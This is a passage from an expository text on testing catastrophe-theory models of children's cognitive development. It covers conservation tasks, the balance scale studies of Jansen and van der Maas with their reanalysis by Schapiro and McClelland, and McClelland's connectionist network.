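Preece modeled conservation of weight. An experimenter takes two equal balls of clay and rolls one into a longer and longer sausage. Preece expected a nonconserver to say first that the sausage is heavier because it is longer, and then to switch to saying it is lighter because it is thinner. His control variables were the thickness of the clay and cognitive capacity. The jump is between two wrong answers, so the model does not describe how a child becomes a conserver. To include the right answer, Preece added a feature of the butterfly catastrophe, a more complicated shape that needs four control variables, but he had specified only two.

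The main smooth rival is older. In 1969 John Flavell and Joachim Wohlwill turned Piaget's account of the change into a four-phase model with the equation

P = P_a × P_b^(1 − k).

P is the probability that a child solves an item, and P_a is the probability that the child has the necessary mental operation. P_b, between 0 and 1, depends on how hard the item is, and k measures how far the child has overcome that difficulty. In the first phase, P_a and k are both zero, so the child always fails. In the second phase, P_a rises to 1. In the third, k rises to 1, and in the fourth, the child always succeeds. For an item with P_b = 0.5, P rises from 0 to 0.5 during the second phase and from 0.5 to 1 during the third. However fast P rises, each set of values gives only one P, so there is never a second stable state.

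Flavell and Wohlwill also expected children to waver during the second phase. Van der Maas and Molenaar object that wavering does not follow from the equation, and they count it as a prediction that only the cusp makes. This seems too strict, because the smooth model also predicts that a child in the middle of the climb will waver from item to item. A child with an even chance on each of six independent items will get three right on average, with a standard deviation of 1.2, and will often answer the same item differently on two occasions. A child whose chance is 0 or 1 will not vary in this way. The smooth model does not, however, predict that a child will get everything wrong one day, everything right the next, and then everything wrong again.

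### Two peaks in the scores

In 1970 Peter Bentler published the scores of 560 children aged 4 to 8 on the standard conservation test, which he had developed with Marcel Goldschmid. Piaget distinguished nonconservers, partial conservers and conservers, so Bentler expected three peaks in the scores. He did not find them and concluded that the data did not support stages. Van der Maas and Molenaar plotted his frequency table and found two peaks, with most children scoring very low or very high. They argue that two peaks should be expected, because partial conservers have no method of their own and will score in one peak or the other. They judged the peaks by eye and said that a mixture test should follow.

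Other studies are consistent with Bentler's data. In 1981 Tabor and Kendler gave children another of Piaget's tasks, class inclusion, which asks, for example, whether a bunch of flowers contains more roses or more flowers. They also gave the children a control task that they expected to produce a single peak in the distribution of scores, and only the class-inclusion task produced two peaks.

These results rule out slow improvement, but the children could still have improved quickly and smoothly, starting at different ages, as the 300 simulated children did. Van der Maas and Molenaar also plotted Bentler's data in eight half-year age bands, but two children in the same band can still start to improve months apart.

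Right-or-wrong scoring might still explain the two peaks. Against this, van der Maas and Molenaar add to their reply to Zahler and Sussmann that other tests made of equally difficult right-or-wrong items produce a single peak. But such items can produce two peaks when ability varies widely, as the earlier example with a bell curve of ability showed.

Items without right-or-wrong scoring give a better answer. In these, a computer screen shows a filled glass and an empty one of a different width, and the child raises or lowers the level in the empty glass until the amounts seem equal. The 721 answers that Hartelman and Molenaar analysed came from one such item. Children could choose almost any level, but their answers clustered around the correct level and a level 0.75 cm higher, which matched the height of the water in the first glass. Older children copied the height less often and answered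 correctly more often. *Detecting and modelling developmental transitions* (Hartelman, Van Der Maas and Molenaar, 1998) discusses how to apply the detection criteria in conservation research, and Hartelman and Molenaar cite it for similar results on two of the other three items.

The scoring cannot have created these two clusters. But Hartelman and Molenaar's test for a bifurcation in them has another weakness besides its use of age. It makes the evidence look stronger than it is by treating the 721 answers as independent, although they came from only 101 children with up to 11 sessions each.

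### Testing every three weeks

Piaget's method of interviewing children about their answers takes too long for frequent testing, so Van der Maas and Molenaar wrote a computer version that children could take by themselves in the classroom. It builds on the work of the psychologist Robert Siegler, who inferred a child's rule from the pattern of answers to different types of item.

Half of the main items are like the one with the narrow glass, where the amounts are equal but look different. In the other half, two glasses of the same width start with different amounts, and the contents of one are poured into a glass just wide or narrow enough to make the levels match. A child who judges by height gets both types wrong, while a child who has only learned to say "the same" gets just the first type right. Easier items, on which height gives the right answer, identify children who are guessing.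 In a trial, the computer test matched a clinical interview on whether the child was a conserver for 79 of 94 children aged 6 to 11. The computer test's reliability was 0.88.

The main study followed 101 children from four classes at one school, aged 6.2 to 10.6 years at the start. They had 11 test sessions over seven months, each with six main items and two easy ones, and completed 846 of the 1,111 planned tests. About 80% of the completed tests fitted either the height rule or the fully correct pattern, so mixtures of the two were uncommon.

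Van der Maas and Molenaar classified 31 children as transitional because they used both the height rule and the correct strategy during the seven months. The scores of 24 of these children rose sharply from one session to the next. Among the rest, a few fell back to wrong answers and some used rare strategies for a while. The scores of the 70 other children stayed flat, with almost no difference between the first session and the last. These flat scores are limited evidence, because a child who moved from the height rule to correct answers would have been classified as transitional.

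Three weeks is long enough for a fast, smooth climb, and van der Maas and Molenaar acknowledge that acceleration could explain the data. The interval may also have been longer for some children. Judging by its degrees of freedom, their regression on the 24 sharp risers used 186 scores, but 24 children taking 11 tests each would have produced 264. If a child missed a session next to the jump, the tests before and after the jump would have been at least six weeks apart.

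One child gives stronger evidence. This child's answers went from consistently wrong to consistently right during a pause of about 30 seconds between two parts of one test session, and they stayed right in every later session. Capacity and misleadingness can hardly have changed much in that time, so this looks like a sudden jump in the strict sense. But the evidence comes from only one child, and something in the first part of the test may have given the child the idea, in which case the jump had an abrupt cause.

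### What the regression shows

For the regression, van der Maas and Molenaar shifted each of the 24 series in time so that the sharp rises lined up. They then predicted the scores from two variables, a straight line over sessions and a step that went from zero to one at the rise. Together these explained 88% of the variance. The step was highly significant (t = 20.25), but the line was not (t = 1.57). The step alone also explained more of the variance than a sixth-order polynomial did, which is a smooth curve with up to five bends.

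Lining up the series made sense because averaging 24 children who jump at different times produces a slow rise that hides the jumps. But the procedure favours the step. Van der Maas and Molenaar chose these children because their scores rose sharply, and used the same scores to decide where to place the step. A step placed at the largest rise in a series of unrelated random numbers would explain only a few percent of the variance, so the procedure did not produce the result from random variation alone. Still, the step would fit well whatever had caused the rise.

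Suppose that each of the 24 children climbed evenly from two to eight correct answers over three weeks instead of jumping. With a test every three weeks and no measurement error, each child would have one intermediate score. If the scores were aligned at each child's largest rise, a step would still explain about 97% of the variance. A six-week climb would reduce that to about 94%. A figure of 88% therefore does little to show whether the children jumped.

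The straight line is more useful because it detects a slow climb, which leaves scores sloping upward on both sides of the step. With as much scatter as in the real data, a six-week climb should give the line a t of about 4.6, and a three-week climb about 2.2. The observed 1.57 is too low for six-week climbs but compatible with three-week ones. These figures are rough because they assume that no child missed a test. For the children selected, the regression supports van der Maas and Molenaar's description of a change that was over within about three weeks, but it cannot show that the change was a jump.

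The line and the polynomial are the wrong models to compare with the step for that purpose, because a logistic curve, which becomes a step at its steepest, would have fitted at least as well as the step. The proportion of transitional children who rose sharply, 24 out of 31, is better evidence than the 88%, because the 31 include the children who did something else.

### Wavering and "the same" to everything

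Anomalous variance was hard to measure because the variance of a score made up of right-or-wrong items depends on the score. It is largest in the middle of the range and zero at either end. Van der Maas and Molenaar tried three other measures. For one, they repeated four items at the end of the test to see whether children changed their answers. Transitional children did, but children in the residual group, who mostly guessed or used irrelevant strategies, changed theirs more. For another, they counted how often children alternated between strategies, but this did not single out the transitional group either.

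The third measure was the use of unusual strategies, such as answering "the same" to every item, even when the amounts differed. Excluding guessers, children did this in 27 tests, 15 of them taken by transitional children.

| Group | Children | Completed tests | Tests with "the same" to everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonconservers | 42 | 381 | 5 (1.3%) |
| Transitional | 31 | 249 | 15 (6.0%) |
| Conservers | 20 | 157 | 4 (2.5%) |
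| Residual | 8 | 59 | 3 (5.1%) |

If this strategy were equally common in all four groups, a distribution this uneven would occur about 1% of the time. But that calculation treats the 27 tests as independent, and some may have come from the same child. The residual group also used the strategy almost as often as the transitional group, although three tests are too few to conclude much from. The timing is more suggestive, since seven transitional children used the strategy just before they began to answer correctly. Van der Maas and Molenaar think these children had discovered that pouring leaves equal amounts equal and applied this too widely, but say only the children's own explanations could confirm it.

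They are not sure that the strategy counts as anomalous variance. It also causes a problem for another flag, because a child who says "the same" to everything gets three of the six main items right, exactly halfway between the two peaks. If children can use this strategy consistently, even briefly, it looks more like an intermediate stage than an unstable point between two stable states. The strategy was rare enough that the cusp could still be a good approximation, but the result supports Piaget's idea of intermediate reasoning better.

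Other evidence of wavering is just as ambiguous. Flavell and Wohlwill reanalysed Uzgiris's 1964 data and found roughly the wavering they expected, although it was more common than predicted in the third phase, when it should have been declining. Other psychologists found children whose gestures about a conservation problem conflicted with their words. Van der Maas and Molenaar count such conflicts as anomalous variance, but a child who is improving smoothly could show them too.

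### Stretching and folding the clay

Hysteresis should be easier to interpret, because an experimenter can vary how misleading an item looks. Van der Maas and Molenaar followed Preece's suggestion and used clay. A child compared a ball with a roll that was lengthened from 10 cm to 20, 40 and then 80 cm, and then shortened through the same lengths back to 10 cm. Under the delay convention, a child in the bifurcation set should switch answers as the roll gets longer, and switch back only when it is shorter than it was at the first switch.

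Of 65 children, 43 always said that the weights were equal, four gave the same wrong answer every time, and ten changed their answers in no interpretable way. The remaining eight children produced 11 patterns, counting repeat tests of two of them. Three patterns had only one switch. The other eight were of three types, and an example of each is shown below. "Ball" and "roll" indicate which object the child judged heavier.

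| Type | 10 cm | 20 cm | 40 cm | 80 cm | 40 cm | 20 cm | 10 cm | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | same | same | same | ball | ball | same | same | 2 |
| Maxwell | ball | roll | roll | roll | roll | roll | ball | 1 |
| Reversed | same | same | ball | ball | same | same | same | 5 |

Van der Maas and Molenaar label all three types as hysteresis, though they call the reversed type a "strange phenomena". In the reversed type, children switch back at a greater length than they switched out, which neither the delay nor the Maxwell convention predicts. Children could switch at three places on the way out and three on the way back, so if they picked among them at random, the three types would be equally common. Two of the eight patterns were delay patterns, so these children showed no tendency to hold on to their old answers.

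The results do not fit Preece's model well either. Among the children whose answers formed an interpretable pattern, two switched from one wrong answer to the other as the roll became longer. Both first said that the ball was heavier and then that the roll was, whereas Preece had predicted the opposite order.

The experiment was not a strong test. Only children in transition should show hysteresis, and most of this sample already understood conservation. The length also doubled or halved at each step, so the experiment could have missed a narrow hysteresis loop. Van der Maas and Molenaar call the results inconclusive and say it would have been naive to expect a convincing demonstration on the first attempt. In their closing discussion, though, they say the few hysteresis patterns suggest a cusp, which is more than these patterns can support.

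They also gave a computer version with liquid to 80 children from the longitudinal study. Four children showed a hysteresis pattern and two showed a single switch. Three of these six belonged to the transitional group, compared with about two expected by chance. The test took place between sessions 7 and 8, and one of the three answered as a nonconserver in every session before it and as a conserver in every session after it. The test itself may have caused this child's change.

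### Arguing with the child

Piaget's interviews included countersuggestion, in which the experimenter listens to a child's answer and reasons, then argues for the opposite answer. Piaget regarded a child who gave in as transitional. Van der Maas and Molenaar reinterpret countersuggestion as a test for a second stable state. A child with only one stable state should resist the argument, while a child with two may be pushed into the other. They suggest that a child who can be argued back and forth repeatedly shows a kind of hysteresis, though they are unsure whether countersuggestion counts as changing a control variable.

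Arguing with a child is probably better described as moving the ball while leaving the landscape alone. If so, it would be a more direct test of bistability than the clay experiment, and it would not require knowing the control variables. A child with a single stable state might agree for a moment but should soon go back to the old answer, while a child with two could keep the new one. A child who resists may still have a second state, because the argument may have been too weak to carry the ball over the ridge.

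Countersuggestion is hard to interpret because children sometimes agree with adults to be polite. Van der Maas and Molenaar mentioned this problem and did not include countersuggestion in the computer test. An experimenter could reduce the problem by letting the child answer a new set of items later, on a computer with no adult present.

### The flags without evidence

Van der Maas and Molenaar state that they had not demonstrated divergence of linear response, critical slowing down or divergence. In their 1992 article, they suggest looking at training to test for the first. If training is a small disturbance, it should have a large effect on children close to a jump and little effect on others. The closest thing to evidence is a 1986 study by Breckinridge Church and Goldin-Meadow, which found that transitional children were especially sensitive to training. But a child on the steep part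 of a smooth curve would also gain more from training than a child on the flat part.

Many experiments tried to train nonconservers, but researchers usually chose children with low scores on a single test. Transitional children who are still in the lower state also score low, so van der Maas and Molenaar point out that success in training such a group does not refute Piaget.

They suggested measuring reaction times to test for critical slowing down, which a computer test makes possible, but reported no results. The time a child takes to answer may not reflect the time a disturbed state takes to recover. Repeating the items at intervals after a countersuggestion would measure recovery more directly.

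For divergence, they proposed testing the same children under poor conditions and then under good ones. Under poor conditions most children should guess. Under good conditions the group should split, with some children scoring above chance and others below it. This split would not prove divergence, because distraction or anxiety under the poor conditions could have hidden an existing difference between children who judge by height and children who understand conservation. To exclude this, researchers would have to start with children who are closely matched on capacity and misleadingness. At the time of the 1995 chapter, van der Maas and Molenaar had not yet fitted their model to measurements of either.

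## Children's reasoning about the balance scale

The balance scale task is better for testing hysteresis than the clay experiment, because an experimenter can change one feature in small, equal steps and test hundreds of children on paper. Bärbel Inhelder and Jean Piaget introduced the task in 1958. Each arm of the scale has evenly spaced pegs, and one peg on each arm holds a pile of weights. All the weights are equally heavy, and a pin holds the scale still. The child says which side would go down without the pin, or whether the scale would balance. The answer depends on the torque on each side, which is the number of weights multiplied by their distance from the middle. For example, a side with three weights on the second peg (a torque of 6) goes down against a side with one weight on the fifth peg (a torque of 5).

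### Siegler's four rules

In 1976 Robert Siegler proposed that children reason about the balance scale using one of four rules. Under Rule I, a child compares only the number of weights. Under Rule II, the child also considers distance, but only when both sides have the same number of weights. Under Rule III, the child always considers both weight and distance, and guesses or muddles through when the two favor different sides. Under Rule IV, a person compares torques, which only a minority of adolescents and adults do. Siegler designed six types of item to show which rule a child uses.

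| Item type | Rule I | Rule II | Rule III | Rule IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same weights, same distances | right | right | right | right |
| Only the weights differ | right | right | right | right |
| Only the distances differ ("distance items") | wrong | right | right | right |
| Conflict, side with more weights falls | right | right | guess | right |
| Conflict, side with greater distance falls | wrong | wrong | guess | right |
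| Conflict, scale balances | wrong | wrong | guess | right |

The step from Rule I to Rule II therefore changes only the answers to distance items. A child using Rule I answers "balance" to every distance item and is always wrong, scoring below chance as nonconservers do.

Siegler assigned a child to a rule if enough of the child's answers matched it, but his cut-off was arbitrary. In *Statistical Test of the Rule Assessment Methodology by Latent Class Analysis* (1997), Brenda Jansen and Han van der Maas proposed using latent class analysis instead, which assumes that every child belongs to one of a few classes. It estimates the size of each class and how likely its members are to get each item right, so the data determine how many slips to allow for. With this method, they found most of Siegler's rules again, along with some new ones. Some children alternated between Rule II and Rule III,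 and Jansen and van der Maas think the step between those two rules may be gradual rather than a jump.

### The hysteresis test

Jansen and van der Maas (2001), in *Evidence for the phase transition from Rule I to Rule II*, looked for five flags: bimodality, inaccessibility, sudden jump, hysteresis and divergence. Their first experiment tested 314 children aged 6 to 10. The behaviour variable was the number of distance items a child got right. Siegler had suggested that children using Rule I do not notice the distances at all, so Jansen and van der Maas chose the ability to notice distance as the normal variable, b. They could not change this ability directly, but could make the distances easier to notice by making them more unequal. They chose the number of weights as the splitting variable, a.

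The hysteresis test had nine distance items. On the left, the weights stayed on the first peg. On the right, they moved outwards one peg at a time from the second peg to the sixth, and then back again. The difference in distance therefore went 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1. Nobody told the children whether their answers were right.

In a control series, the difference in distance stayed at three while the color of the weights changed from black to white and back to black. Any change in answers here could not be due to a change in distance. Each child took a pretest, one of the two series, a posttest, the other series and then a test for divergence.

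With 0 for a wrong answer and 1 for a right one, the patterns of interest look like this.

| Pattern | Example | Children, hysteresis test | Children, control series |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hysteresis | 000111100 | 7 | 0 |
| Sudden jump, with no return | 000111111 | 26 | 9 |
| Maxwell (both switches at the same difference) | 000111000 | 11 | 0 |

These counts come from Schapiro and McClelland's (2009) reanalysis of the original data in *A connectionist model of a continuous developmental transition*. Of the other children, 100 got all nine items of the hysteresis test wrong, as Rule I predicts, and 102 got all nine right. Another 50 gave some other pattern of answers, and 18 left items unanswered.

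The pretest and posttest each had three distance items, one weight item and two conflict items. Jansen and van der Maas left one conflict item per test out of the analysis. On the remaining five items, a child using Rule I would score one and a child using Rule II would score four. Scores peaked at one and four on both tests, with fewer children in between. On the divergence test, which had six distance items, scores peaked at zero and six.

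Jansen and van der Maas did not find divergence. They had predicted that scores would split more sharply on items with five weights per side than on items with one, because more weights should make the weight dimension more salient, but the two distributions did not differ significantly.

A second experiment gave an adapted version of the test to 302 children of the same ages. Jansen and van der Maas concluded from the two experiments that four of the five flags were clearly present, and that this strongly supported a discontinuity. They gave hysteresis the most weight because they considered it sufficient evidence on its own.

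Schapiro and McClelland disagree. They think most children become sensitive to distance gradually, and that this sensitivity can increase a little during the test. They point out that three of the seven hysteresis loops were only one step wide, and that half of the 26 jumps happened between the first and second items, where the difference in distance was still small. They also built a neural network that changes only in small steps, and it produced the same four flags.

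### Could careless answers produce hysteresis?

At the error rates in Jansen and van der Maas's latent class analysis, careless answering would produce fewer than one hysteresis pattern in the whole sample. Children in the Rule I class got a distance item right 2% to 3% of the time, and children in the Rule II class got one wrong 10% to 16% of the time. To show hysteresis by accident, a child using Rule I would need two lucky answers in the right places (000011000, where 1 is a correct answer), and a child using Rule II would need at least three slips in the right places (001111110). On the pretest, about 163 children were in the Rule I class, about 122 were in the Rule II class, and another 28 got most items of every type wrong.

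More guessing would not produce many more hysteresis patterns. If a child has the same chance of success on every item, the probability of a hysteresis pattern is at most about 1.4%, whatever that chance is. A sample made up entirely of such children would produce, on average, no more than four or five.

Careless answers explain more of the sudden jumps. Thirteen children got only the first item wrong, as a child using Rule II would after one slip at the start. Slips at the estimated rates would produce about five such patterns. This weakens Schapiro and McClelland's point about small differences in distance. Without those five, about eight jumps remain at a difference of two, compared with two, five and six at differences of three, four and five.

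Graded sensitivity is a much stronger rival explanation for hysteresis. Suppose a child's chance of a right answer is 5% when the difference in distance is one, and 20%, 50%, 80% and 95% as it rises to five. The chance depends only on the current item, so the child has no second stable state and no memory of earlier items. Such a child would still show a hysteresis pattern 18% of the time, because answers near the middle of the curve vary. If about 40 of the 314 children were like this, they would produce the seven hysteresis patterns, along with about seven Maxwell patterns and about 25 that fit none of the three types. These numbers are compatible with the observed counts.

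To rule this explanation out, researchers need to know how many children produced reversed patterns, such as 001111000, in which the child switches back at a greater difference than the one that prompted the first switch. The series of items is the same forwards and backwards, so a child without memory is as likely to produce a reversed pattern as a hysteresis pattern. Schapiro and McClelland's breakdown does not list reversed patterns separately, so any children who produced them would be among the 50 unclassified. Reversed patterns were the more common type in the clay experiment. If about seven children produced them here, the evidence for hysteresis would disappear.

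### Learning during the test

The sudden jumps are harder to explain without some lasting change in the child. A child with graded sensitivity and no memory would almost never answer wrongly at first and then correctly all the way back to the smallest difference. Jumps were also almost three times as common on the hysteresis test as on the control series. Of the 155 children who scored one on the pretest and completed both tests, 54 scored higher on the posttest and only two scored lower.

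This change could be a switch between two stable states, or the child could have learned that distance matters. In the cusp model, a child who has moved to the upper state stays there unless the difference in distance becomes small enough. A return to wrong answers at a smaller difference would help distinguish the two explanations, but the test already began at one, the smallest possible difference on a distance item.

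The child may also have taken the series as a hint. When only one thing changes from picture to picture, a child may conclude that the experimenter thinks it is important. The control series doesn't rule this out, because only greyness changed in it, and that wouldn't hint at distance. A hint would abruptly change what the child knows, so a jump that followed it would not count as a catastrophe.

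A model can produce these patterns without having two stable states, even if its use of distance is all-or-nothing. In *Modeling developmental transitions on the balance scale task* (2003), Van Rijn, van Someren and van der Maas proposed a computer model that detects a difference in distance only when it is large enough. According to Schapiro and McClelland, each detection makes the model more likely to detect a difference again. When this effect is small, the model produces the Maxwell pattern. A medium effect produces hysteresis, and a large one produces a sudden jump.

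### How many children should be in transition?

Schapiro and McClelland stress that large jumps were rare. Only 11 of the 314 children jumped at a difference of four or five. But a sample tested once should contain few children in transition if the transition is short. Suppose the children's ages are spread evenly over five years, and every child moves from Rule I to Rule II during that time. If each child spends six months in the bifurcation set, where both rules are stable, about 31 of the 314 will be in it on the day of the test. If each spends six weeks there, the number will be about seven.

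Not all of those children would show hysteresis, because that requires switching up and back within the range of distances on the test. A child who switches up within the range but would switch back only below it will show a sudden jump, and one whose switching points both lie outside it will appear to use one rule throughout. It therefore makes sense to count jumps as well, after subtracting the nine on the control series. That leaves 17 jumps and seven hysteresis patterns, or 24 children, which implies a transition lasting between four and five months. If only half the children made the step between the ages of 6 and 10, the estimate would double.

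The smooth explanation gives a similarly plausible figure. Under the same assumptions, forty children with graded sensitivity would mean that each child spends seven or eight months on the steep part of the curve. The small number of children in transition is therefore not evidence for either explanation.

### Scores between the peaks

Schapiro and McClelland's other main argument concerns the 54 children whose scores rose from one. If these children had switched from Rule I to Rule II, most should have scored four on the posttest. Only 20 did, while 17 scored two, 14 scored three and 3 scored five. So 57% scored between the peaks, which Schapiro and McClelland take as a sign of gradual change.

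The latent class analysis predicts almost the same numbers without any gradual change. Of the children who scored one on the pretest, 99 scored one again on the posttest. Given the posttest error rates for Rule I, a group with 99 scores of one should also include about 12 scores of two from lucky answers. A Rule II group with 20 scores of four should include about 12 scores of three and three of two. The predicted totals are 15 scores of two and 13 of three, close to the 17 and 14 observed.

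That agreement depends on treating the errors as slips, but they do not look like ordinary slips. Children in the Rule II class got 10% of distance items and 2% of weight items wrong on the pretest, and 16% and 5% on the posttest. Carelessness should affect both types about equally. The extra errors on distance items suggest that these children did not always take distance into account, even when the weights were equal. Their sensitivity to distance may have been graded, or some of them may have switched back and forth between the two rules.

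The analysis could not show which, because it required all three distance items to have the same chance of success within each class, Rule I and Rule II. Judging by the test items that Schapiro and McClelland list, two of the three had a distance difference of two and the third had a difference of one. If children found the third item harder, that would be direct evidence of graded sensitivity, but the constraint would hide the difference by averaging across the items.

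Schapiro and McClelland object to the constraints for another reason. Jansen and van der Maas fitted three classes to the pretest and, separately, four to the posttest. In the published results, the Rule II class shrank from 39% of children to 32%, even though scores had improved. Schapiro and McClelland then sorted the answers from both tests into the same set of classes.

| Classes used | Rule I, pretest to posttest | Rule II, pretest to posttest |
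|---|---|---|
| Different classes for each test (published) | 52% to 37% | 39% to 32% |
| Pretest classes for both | 52% to 37% | 39% to 50% |
| Posttest classes for both | 52% to 37% | 24% to 32% |

The apparent decline of Rule II was therefore an artefact. The posttest analysis had a separate class for Rule III, which included some children whom the pretest analysis would have put under Rule II. The fall in Rule I is the same in all three versions, so this criticism hardly affects the step that Jansen and van der Maas were studying. Schapiro and McClelland's more basic objection, which does affect it, is that latent class analysis assumes a few distinct classes from the start, so finding them is weak evidence that children fall into distinct groups.

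### The torque difference effect

If children take distance into account by degrees, they should do better when the two sides differ more. In the 1980s, Ralph Ferretti and Earl Butterfield found that children were more likely to answer as a more advanced rule would predict when the difference in torque was larger. Siegler's rules do not predict this, since a child using Rule I should say "balance" whenever the weights are equal, no matter how much the distances differ.

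Jansen and van der Maas replied that the effect occurs only at extreme differences. Schapiro and McClelland re-examined Ferretti and Butterfield's 1986 results and saw accuracy rising across the whole range of differences. They also cite experiments by Friedrich Wilkening and Norman Anderson in which children could give graded answers instead of choosing among three. A weighted combination of weight and distance described those answers better than a set of rules did. The answer format may matter, because a child who must choose "left", "right" or "balance" cannot express a slight leaning.

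The Maxwell patterns look like the same effect within a single child, who gets the large differences right and the small ones wrong in both directions. But they are not decisive, because noise can remove hysteresis from a system with two stable states.

The divergence test gives some evidence against a graded response to torque. In every item the distances differed by two, so the torques differed by two with one weight on each side and by ten with five. A child who responded to torque should have done better on the items with five weights, but scores on the two sets did not differ significantly. This result does not rule out graded sensitivity to distance alone, which Schapiro and McClelland propose.

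Response times also raise doubts about the rules. In a 2003 study, van der Maas and Jansen found that children using Rule II took unexpectedly long on items with unequal weights, even though children following that rule should ignore distance on those items. The researchers concluded that these children pay more attention to distance than Siegler had thought.

### Making the step happen

Jansen, Raijmakers and Visser (2007), in *Rule transition on the balance scale task*, tried to trigger the step in a further 420 children. An experimenter used a wooden scale to present a series of problems to each school class. In one version, based on the hysteresis test, the difference in distance grew from item to item. The children took a test before the series, immediately after it and again two weeks later.

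Among children who began with Rule I, 46% moved to Rule II after the series with growing distances, whether or not the experimenter showed them the correct answers. Only 6% did so after a control series without correct answers. Differences between school classes could have contributed to this gap, because all the children in a class received the same series. But the gap is large, and it supports treating distance as something that drives the change. The improvement was still there two weeks later, so it was more than a brief after-effect of thinking about distance.

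The 46% is surprisingly high for the cusp model, which predicts that only children in or near the bifurcation set will switch after so small a change in conditions. Even if all 33 children who showed hysteresis or a sudden jump in the 2001 experiment had started with Rule I, they would have been only about a fifth of the children using that rule. Either far more children were ready to switch in 2007, or watching an experimenter move the weights outwards taught them something new.

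Some children in the control series saw the correct answers, and nearly all of those who had started with Rule I abandoned it. Only 13% moved to Rule II and 29% to Rule III, while the remaining 57% gave answers that matched none of Siegler's rules. If Rule I and Rule II were the only stable states within reach, a disturbed child should have settled into one of them. But learning that an answer was wrong is a large disturbance, and it may change which states are stable as well as the child's current state.

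## Neural networks trained on the balance scale

Researchers can only infer from a child's answers whether sensitivity to distance grows gradually, but they can check this directly in a neural network because everything it has learned is stored as numbers they can read. In 1989 the psychologist James McClelland built a small network that learned the balance scale task through small adjustments alone. Developmental psychologists then looked for catastrophe flags in it and disagreed about what they found.

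### McClelland's network

The network described in *Nature, Nurture, and Connections* (McClelland and Jenkins, 1991) is a set of simple units joined by connections of varying strength. Twenty input units represent a problem. Each side of the scale has five units for the number of weights and five for the peg's distance from the center, and each problem turns on one weight unit and one distance unit per side. Nothing in this input indicates that three weights come between two and four. The weight units feed into two hidden units, and the distance units feed into two others. All four hidden units feed into two output units, one for each side of the scale. If one output unit's activity exceeds the other's by more than a third of the full activity range, the network's answer is that the more active unit's side goes down. Otherwise the answer is "balance".

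The connections start at random strengths. During training, the network receives problems with the correct answers, and a procedure called back-propagation changes each connection in proportion to how much the change would reduce the error. With up to five weights and five pegs on each side, there are 625 possible problems. To represent children's greater experience with weight, McClelland listed each of the 125 problems with equal distances five times in the training list for some runs and ten times for others. With ten copies, the weights differ in 80% of the listed problems, but the distances differ in only 29%.

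McClelland ran the simulation four times, for 100 rounds of training (epochs) each. For about the first ten epochs, the network answered "balance" to every problem. After a brief transition, it followed Siegler's Rule I, which considers only weight, for many epochs. After a short, inconsistent period, it followed Rule II, which also uses distance when the weights are equal. Later, its answers became variable when weight and distance favoured different sides, and at times they fitted Rule IV, the correct rule. Outside the initial period, 85% of the tests met Siegler's criteria for one of his four rules, compared with about 90% for children. The network contains no rules, and training changes its connection strengths only a little at a time.

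McClelland and Jenkins attribute the plateaus to the way connections depend on one another. Strengthening a connection from an input unit to a hidden unit has little effect on the answer while the hidden unit's connections to the output are weak. Strengthening those output connections also helps little while the hidden unit's activity is unrelated to the right answer. Both kinds of connection therefore grow slowly at first, then faster as each makes the other more useful, and level off when little error remains.

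The shape of the curve already appears in a chain of just two connections, with strengths u and v. Suppose that the chain works correctly when its overall strength s = uv is 1, and that training moves u and v downhill on the squared error (1 − uv)²/2. If u and v start out equal, then

ds/dt = 2s(1 − s).

This is the Verhulst equation, on which van Geert based his growth models. Starting from s = 0.0001, the chain takes 3.5 units of time to reach a tenth of its final strength, and only 2.2 more to reach nine tenths. In the landscape picture, the ball starts on the nearly flat top of a ridge. It stays near the top for a while, although no valley holds it there, and then rolls into the only valley. The plateau and the steep rise are real, but they only show growth accelerating.

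The rule for converting the network's outputs into answers makes the rise look even sharper. In one run, the distance connections had begun to become organised between epochs 20 and 40, while the answers still followed Rule I. The outputs were shifting, but not enough to leave the range that is scored as "balance".

McClelland and Jenkins acknowledge that the result depends on assuming extra practice with weight and separate hidden units for weight and distance. With equal practice, the network would learn to use both at the same rate. Without separate hidden units, they write, the stages are much less clear.

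### Tests on the original network

Raijmakers, Van Koten and Molenaar (1996), in *On the validity of simulating stagewise development by means of PDP networks*, repeated these simulations and applied tests based on catastrophe theory to the network's performance. (PDP, or parallel distributed processing, is McClelland's name for this approach.) They found no evidence of a stage transition. Similar analyses of children's data had found such evidence, so they concluded that networks of this kind cannot reproduce the transition seen in children.

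They also trained networks on a discrimination-shift task, in which a learner sorts objects by one feature until the experimenter changes which answers count as correct. There, too, the networks seemed to learn links between particular stimuli and responses rather than general rules.

Jansen and van der Maas reached a similar conclusion in their 1997 paper, reporting that latent class models did not fit the network's answers. Graded sensitivity to distance would explain the poor fit. A half-trained network gets a distance difference of four right and a difference of one wrong, so distance items would differ in difficulty within a class, whereas Jansen and van der Maas assumed they were equally hard for children in the same class.

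Schapiro and McClelland reran the 1989 network on the test that Jansen and van der Maas later gave to children, and got a more mixed result. They trained ten networks and tested each after every epoch from 5 to 60, treating each of the 560 test sessions as one child. The network has only five pegs per side, so the difference in distance on the hysteresis test went 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1. The distribution of scores had two peaks, in the same places as the children's. But no session showed hysteresis or a sudden jump, and 91 showed the Maxwell pattern, in which the network switches answers at the same difference in distance on the way up and on the way down.

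The two peaks appear because Schapiro and McClelland pooled sessions from before and after a fast climb, as with the 300 simulated children. Hysteresis was impossible because earlier items could not affect later answers. In a feed-forward network, activation passes only from input to output, so fixed connections give exactly one output for each problem, and they froze the connections during each test session. At this stage the flags performed as van der Maas and Molenaar's ranking predicts, since a smoothly changing system showed bimodality but not hysteresis.

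### Networks that add units

McClelland's network keeps the same structure throughout training. In *Modeling cognitive development on balance scale phenomena*, Shultz, Mareschal and Schmidt (1994) used cascade-correlation, a method in which a network adds hidden units as it learns. They reported that their network fitted children's behavior better than earlier models had, both in the stages children pass through and in their greater success when the difference between the two sides is large.

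Quinlan, van der Maas and colleagues (2007), in *Re-thinking stages of cognitive development*, repeated and extended this work and used latent class analysis to see which rules the networks' answers followed. The answers followed some of the rules that people use, and others that nobody had seen in people. They also found strong evidence that the networks could not master torque. A system can fail in this way and still score well, since one that adds weight and distance instead of multiplying them is right on 92% of the 625 problems, including 74% of those on which weight and distance favour different sides.

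Networks that add units during training are poor candidates for a catastrophe. Adding a unit abruptly changes the network's structure, so a sudden improvement right after it would have an abrupt cause. Van der Maas and Molenaar don't count such cases as catastrophes.

### Noise and attention during the test

Schapiro and McClelland accepted that the original network could not account for the children who changed during the test. They kept the training the same and added two things to the test sessions.

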